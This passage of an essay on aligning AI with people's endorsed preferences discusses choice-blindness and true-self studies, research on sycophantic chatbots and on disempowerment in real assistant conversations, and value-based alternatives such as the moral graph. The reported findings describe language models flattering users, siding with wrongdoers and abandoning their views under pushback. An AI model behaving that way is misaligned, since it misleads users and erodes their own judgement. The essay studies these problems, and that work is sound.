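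False feedback also affects memory. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, people who had missed an alteration later reported a different answer from their original one in 70 per cent of cases, nearly always in the direction of the alteration. For unaltered answers, they reported a different answer in only 19 per cent of cases. Their attitudes may not have changed, since the later questionnaire tested memory. But if Mara's app recorded her answer wrongly and asked her a month later to confirm what she had said, she might confirm the mistake.

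All these experiments concern first-order attitudes, such as which face or policy someone prefers. None secretly reversed an answer to a question like "Do you wish you wanted this less?" A smoker who has tried to quit for ten years would probably notice if someone told her she was glad to crave cigarettes, but Mara, whose only mention of reading was in a feedback form, might not notice if someone reversed what she had said.

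### Observers who see what they approve of

A designer who doubts people's own reports could instead hire annotators to read about users' inner conflicts and mark which desire is authentic in each case, then train the system on their labels. Psychologists have studied a similar judgement by asking people which parts of someone's behaviour reflect that person's "true self".

Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) found that observers were more likely to see a person's true self in behaviour they considered morally good than in behaviour they considered bad. In a second study, observers' own moral values influenced what they took the other person's true self to be. Lee and Feldman (2025) repeated both studies in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, and FORRT's *Value Judgments and the True Self*, an entry in a replication database, lists the result as a success. When observers had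 to choose between options, the effect size (partial eta squared) in the repeat of the first study was 0.20, compared with 0.39 originally, which is still large by the usual conventions.

Joshua Knobe, one of the original experimenters, illustrates the finding with Mark Pierpont, a devotee of the "ex-gay" movement who struggled against his own homosexual desires. The Dish's *The True Self* (2011) quotes Knobe as saying that people will disagree about Pierpont's real self depending on whether they think a gay life is valuable. It also quotes the writer Noah Millman, who bets that Pierpont sees his real self as the one in conflict.

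Suppose the gay teenager who believes his desires are evil uses a system trained on such labels. Annotators from his home town would label his shame authentic and his attraction to boys an intrusion, while annotators who approve of gay relationships would do the reverse. Designers often check labels by measuring how much annotators agree, but the members of each group might agree almost perfectly because they share a moral outlook. The system would then present its annotators' opinion of homosexuality to the teenager as a finding about him.

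Asking annotators what someone values, rather than who he really is, may not avoid the problem. *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014) discusses evidence that observers' moral judgements also affect what they think a person values and whether they think he has shown weakness of will. An annotator who knows that slavery is wrong may therefore deny that Huck is being weak when he fails to turn Jim in, even though Huck himself thinks he is being weak.

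These results don't show that the observers are wrong, since people's good desires may be more their own. But a designer who chose the endorsement test to avoid deciding which desires are good can't rely on labels that depend on such decisions. It would be safer to have annotators record something narrower, such as whether the person says he wants to be rid of a desire, and to let them answer that he hasn't made up his mind.

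### Flattering chatbots

In AI research, sycophancy is a system's tendency to agree with users too much or to flatter them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that eleven language models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had judged every one of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time.

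They then ran three experiments in the United States with 2,405 people. In the first two, people imagined having written one of four such posts and read a reply that approved of what they had done or condemned it. In the third, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an approving or a disapproving chatbot. The table shows how those who got approval differed from those who got disapproval.

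| | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| How far they felt in the right | 62% higher | 43% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | 28% lower | 21% lower | 10% lower |

People rated the approving replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality. In the first and third experiments, they were also 13 per cent more likely to say they would come back with similar questions. In the second experiment, some people were told that a human had written the reply and others that an AI system had. People trusted the AI system less, but its approval affected their judgement of the conflict just as much.

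The comparison exaggerates the effect of flattery alone. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) say they told the disapproving chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". There was no neutral chatbot, so part of the difference may come from criticism making people more apologetic, and the flattering chatbot's higher ratings may come partly from people's dislike of being told off. In the third experiment, nobody had established who was in the wrong, so some of the people who didn't want to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for. The imagined conflicts are better evidence that the advice did harm, at least if the forum's readers judged them correctly.

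A high rating isn't an endorsement in Frankfurt's sense either. People said the reply was good and they would return, but nobody asked whether they were glad to be someone who likes such replies. Many described the flattering chatbot as "objective" or "fair", so their approval seems to have rested partly on a mistake. After collecting the ratings in the third experiment, the experimenters told everyone whether their chatbot had been instructed to agree or disagree. If they had then asked for the ratings again, they would have learned whether people still liked the chatbot after learning why it behaved as it did, which is close to Colburn's test for covert influence.

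### Ratings and regret in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for similar effects outside the laboratory, using 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The study counts people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not true to their own values, or their actions don't fit those values.

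A single conversation rarely reveals what someone values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. For example, they looked for users who kept asking whether they were wrong and accepted whatever verdict Claude gave. A language model rated each relevant conversation on a four-level scale, and over 95 per cent of its ratings in a test set were within one level of a human's. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, there was severe potential for distorted beliefs in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, for distorted value judgements in 1 in 2,100 and for distorted actions in 1 in 6,000. Milder cases were much more common.

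Users mostly asked for this, requesting verdicts on their partners' characters or the exact words of a message to send, and they seldom pushed back. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that people may simply have a robust desire to defer. If so, some of these users could endorse deferring to Claude as sincerely as the wife in Hill's example endorses deferring to her husband.

Sharma and colleagues analysed over 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was below average when there were signs that a user had actually made a value judgement or taken an action at odds with her own values, but above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs.

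The study compared different conversations, each with its own rating, and didn't follow anyone over time, so it doesn't show that people approved at first and regretted it later. The signs it used to identify distorted judgements and actions also often included expressions of regret, and people who regret a conversation will rate it badly. The result for false beliefs doesn't have this problem and is more worrying. Most of these users went on believing what Claude had confirmed, so asking them again would have produced the same approval.

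The clearest signs of regret come from people who sent romantic partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted. Some of them later wrote "it wasn't me" or said they should have listened to their own intuition. These remarks are closer to reports about endorsement than anything in the experiments, because the users are disowning something they did. However, many of the messages had led to rejection or a worse quarrel, which gave people a motive to disown them. Some might have called the same words their own if the message had worked.

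Sharma and colleagues found no actual distortion of value judgements in the week's sample, although this kind of distortion matters most for endorsement. They could detect it only if a user returned to the same conversation and reported it, and someone who had adopted Claude's standards would have no reason to do that.

Training a system directly on these ratings might teach it to encourage people to defer. But Anthropic's own preference model, which scores answers during training, showed no clear bias of this kind when Sharma and colleagues tested it on 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers. Selecting the answers it scored highest did not much change the share that were disempowering.

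### Telling the failures apart

Suppose Mara tells the app she is glad to want its videos. Her report could fail because she has no settled view, because she has one and misreports it, or because the app produced the view she reports. The table shows what she would probably say if someone asked her again, though nobody has run this experiment.

| What lies behind her "yes" | The app asks again next week | An outsider asks in private | An outsider asks after a month without the app |
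|---|---|---|---|
| A settled endorsement of her own | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No settled endorsement | Varies | Varies | Varies |
| A wish to give the app the answer it seems to want | Yes | No | No |
| Self-deception | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The app's influence, which wears off | Yes | Yes | No |
| The app's influence, which lasts | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Repeated asking is most useful when someone has no settled endorsement. If Mara answered at random, she would have a one in four chance of giving the same answer three times in a row, but only a one in sixteen chance of giving it five times in a row. This works only if each answer is independent of the last, so the app should space the questions out, vary the wording and not remind her what she said before. She should also be able to answer that she doesn't know. Wu's work on training gives a reason not to force an answer in close cases. He reversed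 30 per cent of the labels used to train a small preference model. The model's preferences flipped 40 per cent of the time when the reversed labels were for the closest comparisons, but only 23 per cent of the time when they were for the clearest.

If Mara has a settled view but misreports it, asking more often may just produce the same wrong answer. If she is trying to please the app, having an outsider ask could help, but she might also disclose less, since Cheng and colleagues cite evidence that people already disclose more to AI systems than to other people. Wu suggests having people state their criteria before they choose. Mara could say what makes an evening well spent before the app shows her how she spent hers, which would make it harder to fit the criteria to the result. Self-deception is harder to detect because it looks the same as real endorsement in the data. The designer would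 have to look at what Mara does when acting on her stated view means giving something up, such as whether she keeps a viewing limit that she can't easily override.

When the app itself has produced the endorsement, having an outsider ask about it is not enough. In the experiments with flattering chatbots, the researchers asked the questions, and people still reported the more favourable view of themselves that the chatbot had encouraged. The outsider would probably have to supply something the app left out. Cheng and colleagues found that flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's perspective, so a friend who asked how that person would describe the quarrel might help more than one who asked whether the user was happy with the advice.

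Another AI system may do poorly in the role of outsider. Wu told thirteen language models that they should reconsider a preference they had just explained, and the typical model gave in about 91 per cent of the time. A model that questioned Mara about her endorsement might back down as soon as she disagreed. Sharma and colleagues propose that assistants check in with users periodically, and that developers train them on long-term outcomes rather than immediate satisfaction. But an assistant that has influenced a user can also influence her answer when it checks in.

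A designer could learn more by comparing Mara's answers with ones she gave before she used the app, or by keeping a randomly chosen group of people off it for a few months. If 70 per cent of people with the app were glad to want such videos, compared with 50 per cent of those without it, the app would have produced the endorsement in at least 20 per cent of its users. This group comparison would not show whether Mara was one of them.

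## Values and negotiated standards as rivals to endorsed preferences

Some alignment researchers think that no filter on preferences gives an AI system the right target, even if surveys and control groups could help a designer find out which preferences Mara really endorses. They argue that people form their preferences out of values, reasons and social norms, so a system should learn those instead, or follow standards that people have agreed on for systems of its kind.

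In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) annotated 94 papers on value alignment and found that most don't define values and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in. The paper traces this reliance to the economic theory of revealed preferences, which AI researchers have largely adopted without considering alternatives.

### Where preferences come from

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton, describes a preference as the result of a process. Someone with several options evaluates them in different ways, for example by how funny or how healthy they are. She then weighs these evaluations against each other, as far as she can, and acts on the result. A system that learns only the final ranking lacks her reasons for it, so it may predict her choice badly when a new option appears. For example,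 Mara and a colleague might both prefer novels to videos, Mara because they help her understand people and the colleague because screens give him headaches. A good film might suit Mara but not him.

Weighing values doesn't always produce a ranking. The paper's example is a choice between staying in a democratic country, at severe risk of poverty, and moving to one that offers material security but no political freedom. A person may prefer neither option and still not think them equally good, so a system that must give each a number may choose for her too early.

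Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a system could infer people's reflective preferences, meaning what they would come to want if they thought harder about what they value. But they call this a partial solution, because it works only when preferences change through learning or reasoning. A person's preferences may also change because they drift, because she chooses a new way of life, or because she adapts to an oppressive or addictive environment. Her later preferences are then no better informed than her earlier ones. Social norms can also lead people to prefer things that seem contrary to their own interests. In all these cases, the system needs some further standard to choose between several sets of preferences.

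The endorsement test is supposed to be that standard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to theories that rely on what people would endorse on reflection, such as coherent extrapolated volition, mainly because it is unclear how to put them into practice. That is a fair complaint, but it doesn't show that endorsement is the wrong target. Their point about value change is more damaging, because an evening of the outrage feed might change Mara's approval along with her preferences.

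### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would align each AI system with standards that suit its job. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A general-purpose assistant should act as a good assistant would. It shouldn't assume that it knows what a user wants, and it should leave hard choices to her. It can put her values ahead of her immediate requests, and it can refuse to harm other people on her behalf. It should also let her values change without manipulating them. They argue that developers already train systems on such standards, although developers call this learning preferences. Annotators who compare two answers usually judge which is more helpful or truthful, not which they would enjoy more.

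A comparable standard for Mara's recommender might be how a good librarian would behave. A librarian who saw Mara finish one angry book after another wouldn't keep bringing her angrier ones, but might well suggest a book about string quartets. This standard distinguishes the outrage feed from the music course, which Mara's ratings couldn't do. The standard works only because people already have a fairly clear idea of what librarians should do, and they would disagree about a librarian who steered everybody towards morally improving books. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want assistants to allow "normatively acceptable" kinds of value change, but they don't specify which kinds qualify.

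The librarian would also have to find out whether Mara wants to read more. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that an assistant must learn each user's preferences, and they treat this as separate from learning how to assist. So a designer could adopt their proposal and still use the endorsement test to decide which of Mara's preferences the assistant should help with.

### Thick models of value

Philosophers call a concept thick if it both describes and evaluates, as "healthy" and "funny" do. Preference is a thin concept because it only ranks one thing above another. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes "thick models of value", which specify how values are structured without specifying which values people should have. It compares them to a grammar, which limits how people can form sentences but not what they can say.

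They want companies and markets to use such models too, because values get lost as they pass from users up to investors. A user's desire for meaningful connection becomes engagement for the recommender, then daily active users for the company, then quarterly revenue for investors. They also think that writing values down as plain text is not enough. An instruction to be helpful doesn't settle whether a system should give a student the answers to a take-home exam.

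Some researchers have tried to repair preferences by correcting them for bias or adding meta-preferences. Edelman and colleagues reply that every such repair relies on an outside norm, since somebody has to decide what counts as full information or which circumstances make a choice unreliable. This is true of procedural independence, which requires a view about which influences are manipulative. It is less clearly true of endorsement, because the person supplies the standard herself.

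Thick models also need a source for their norms. Edelman and colleagues describe four kinds of requirement that a model could place on values and norms. The table applies them to a belief that Hill's deferential wife might hold.

| Requirement | Example | "A good wife puts her husband first" |
|---|---|---|
| The right form | A value must be part of living well, not just a means to something else | Passes if she sees serving him as part of living well |
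| A link to real practice | The relevant community must accept a norm | Passes if her community accepts it |
| Basic fitness | People must be able to justify a norm to each other | Depends on who could reasonably reject it |
| Improvement | A new value must correct an error or omission in an older one | Depends on what she valued before, and on who judges |

In many places, the belief would meet the first two requirements. The other two might exclude it, but only with a judgement about what is reasonable or what counts as an error. Edelman and colleagues also hope that thick models will separate value changes that people would endorse on reflection from changes due to pressure or manipulation. This distinction again relies on the tests of endorsement and procedural independence, and they list as an open question how to tell whether a system is helping someone think about her values or subtly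 manipulating her.

### The moral graph

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, built a thick model from interviews with the public. All three also worked on *Full-Stack Alignment*, which uses the study as its main example. They define a value as a set of things a person attends to when making a choice, where attending to them is itself part of living well. If she is choosing a restaurant where she can catch up with an old friend, whether it is open is a practical matter, but whether it allows an intimate conversation reflects something she values.

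The procedure has six steps:

1. A participant picks one of three questions for a chatbot and says what it should consider in its reply. One question comes from a Christian girl who is thinking of having an abortion, and another from the parent of a ten-year-old who won't do his homework. The third asks what weapons the rioters of January 6 used.
2. An interviewer based on the language model GPT-4 asks what the participant pays attention to in choices of this kind. If the participant replies with a slogan, it may ask what good thing the slogan is meant to protect. It can also ask for a story from the participant's own life, or about someone they admire.
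3. The interviewer checks that the items matter to the participant as more than means to an end. It then writes a "values card" with a title, a summary and the list of items, which the participant can edit.
4. GPT-4 writes stories in which a fictional person moves from one participant's value to another's. Each participant reads three stories and says whether the person became wiser.
5. If a majority says yes, the graph gets an arrow from the old value to the new one for that context.
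6. PageRank, an algorithm invented to rank web pages by the links between them, ranks the values.

Klingefjord and colleagues call a new value "wiser" than an old one when someone who learns to choose by the new value no longer needs the old one in that context. The new value may clarify what was really important about the old one, or balance it against something else that matters.

In its usual form, PageRank gives a value $v$ the score

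$$r(v) = \frac{1-d}{N} + d \sum_{u \to v} \frac{r(u)}{n(u)}$$

where $N$ is the number of values, the sum covers every value $u$ with an arrow to $v$, $n(u)$ is the number of arrows leaving $u$, and $d$ is usually 0.85. A value with no outgoing arrows counts as pointing to all values equally. Suppose there are three values, with one arrow from A to B and another from B to C. Their scores are about 0.18, 0.34 and 0.47. B and C have each won one comparison, but C ranks higher because it beat a value that had itself beaten another.

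Klingefjord and colleagues tried the procedure with 500 Americans representative of the country in age, sex and political affiliation. The median participant took 15 minutes, and 97 per cent ended up with a card, including people who began with slogans like "Abortion is murder". The graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle. In a survey afterwards, 89.1 per cent felt the process had represented them well.

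Participants also saw their own card next to one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and 89 per cent thought their card's position was fair. The paper's abstract reports this as 89 per cent finding the whole graph fair, and *Full-Stack Alignment* reports it as agreement that both the process and the output were fair. Both descriptions are broader than the question, which was about the position of the participant's own card.

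The graph may also reveal expertise. The most common value among women who had had or considered an abortion was what the paper calls "Informed Autonomy". As more people took part, it rose in the PageRank order, though it fell slightly in the count of direct votes. This result is encouraging but covers only one value on one question.

Part of the agreement may arise because the cards leave out what people disagree about. In one of the paper's examples, the rule that people should follow a religious leader becomes a card about helping the girl find people with more wisdom and life experience. Someone on the other side could easily accept that card. But a participant who thinks abortion is murder presumably also wants the chatbot to discourage it, and the card omits this. People whose first answers were more ideological were just as likely to say that their values expressed what they care about,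 so the cards captured something important to them, though perhaps not everything.

### What remains of the two tests

Judging one value wiser than another is a kind of reflective endorsement. It applies to what people think is worth attending to, so it is closer to Watson's idea of valuing than to Frankfurt's second-order desires. The main difference is that other people make the judgment. Suppose Mara's card says that a good evening leaves room for silliness. If most participants think that a character who gives this up for self-improvement has become wiser, the graph will rank Mara's value lower even if she disagrees.

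Procedural independence matters here too, because GPT-4 writes each story to make the change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues admit that a convincing story might sway people, and they suggest using true stories from users' conversations in future work. One could also ask GPT-4 to write a story about the opposite change. If most people thought the character in that story had become wiser too, the arrow would show only that GPT-4 writes persuasively. Klingefjord and colleagues also hope that a superintelligence could one day add values and arrows for people to check, but it would presumably be far more persuasive than GPT-4.

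The graph also faces the objection that power can shape the standards people use when they reflect. In a town where most people think a good wife puts her husband first, a majority could sincerely agree that a woman who stopped insisting on her own wishes had become wiser.

### Negotiating from unequal positions

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people an AI system affects to negotiate its standards. They doubt people will ever agree on how to rank all possible outcomes, but think agreeing on norms and principles is much easier. They warn that a single AI system that tried to satisfy all of humanity's preferences would probably produce a "tyranny of creator values", and they want democratic bodies with legitimate authority over AI systems.

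One condition they consider is that everyone should benefit from the agreement, but an agreement reached through unequal bargaining can meet that condition. Suppose a husband and wife have ten free evenings a month, and their household assistant needs a rule about whose plans come first. If they can't agree, he will take four evenings because he controls the car and the money, she will get none, and they will lose the other six to quarrelling. If they agree to split those six equally, he gets seven and she gets three. Both do better than without the rule, but the assistant now enforces his advantage.

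Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognize this problem and say that people might have to start from a fair bargaining position, or that standards might have to be ones nobody can reasonably reject. Either condition would help the wife in this example if somebody with a sound view of what is fair or reasonable applied it. It would do less for Hill's deferential wife, who would not ask for more evenings. Where people fail to agree, the paper suggests following the norms they would hypothetically agree on. This greatly reduces the need for negotiation, but it also means that nobody can refuse the terms by leaving.

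### When norms change

People may also stop accepting a standard after they have agreed on it. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a population in which everyone has a personal assistant. Each assistant keeps a picture of its user's values, based on her past, and pulls her towards it. Meanwhile, society's norms drift and she gradually adapts to them. If we leave out the influence of other people and random changes, she ends up behind the norms by a distance of

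$$\frac{\alpha + \lambda}{\lambda\, w}\; v$$

where $v$ is the speed at which norms drift, $w$ is how quickly she adapts, $\alpha$ is how hard the assistant pulls, and $\lambda$ is how quickly it updates its picture. With the default values from the paper's simulations, which are 0.002 for $v$, 0.05 for $w$ and 0.1 for both $\alpha$ and $\lambda$, she is 0.08 behind. If the assistant didn't pull at all, she would be only 0.04 behind. If it pulled just as hard but updated five times as quickly, she would be 0.048 behind.

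Tomašev and colleagues also simulated a sudden, extreme change in norms. The population recovered quickly when its assistants exerted a weak pull, but stayed far from the new norms when the pull was strong. In the strong-pull case, people kept using their assistants heavily because the assistants still agreed with them. The researchers call this danger value lock-in and recommend systems that adapt over time.

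These results depend on the assumption that current norms are the best ones, so any distance from them is a loss. Tomašev and colleagues say that they are not making ethical claims and that resistance to some social processes "may at times be a moral necessity". But their model can't represent such a case. Huck's sympathy for Jim would count as a failure to adapt to his town. If a country turned against a minority, the assistants that let their users join in soonest would score best.

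### In defence of individual endorsement

A defender of endorsed preferences can say that individual endorsement protects people from standards that others set for them. For example, a gay man might have stopped being ashamed of his desires but still live in a homophobic town. If the townspeople negotiated standards for their assistants, they might agree that a good assistant discourages gay relationships. An assistant that served the preferences he endorses would help him find a partner. It could also avoid locking in his old values by asking him again whenever he seemed to have changed his mind.

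Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would not hold him to the town's standard, because he could reasonably reject it. They think people can each use a system aligned with their own goals where its use hardly affects anyone else. This protects him as long as whoever applies the rule agrees that his love life is his own business, which his neighbours would deny. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also point out that if most annotators are insensitive to antisemitic tropes or sexually demeaning images, a system trained on their judgements will almost certainly cause harm. One remedy they propose is to choose annotators from the people most directly affected. The defender can accept this and add that the man himself is usually the person most affected by what an assistant does with his desires.

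A user may have few other ways to object to the values in a system. Ahmed and colleagues warn that developers increasingly replace human annotators with synthetic data and language models, which could make those values harder to contest. The speaker in *Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, complains that researchers choose different grounds for treating a value decision as legitimate and give little justification for their choice. If developers decide these things without explanation, it matters a good deal to users that they can say which of their own desires they want the system to serve.

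But this defence works best for people who already disagree with those around them. Hill's deferential wife endorses the standards that other people set for her, so an assistant that serves what she endorses would apply those standards on their behalf. An agreed rule that household assistants must ask each adult separately might help her more. Individual endorsement also doesn't protect third parties. A rule against helping to capture people would have protected Jim from Huck's resolution to turn him in, but Huck's town would hardly have agreed to such a rule and would not have let Jim help negotiate it.
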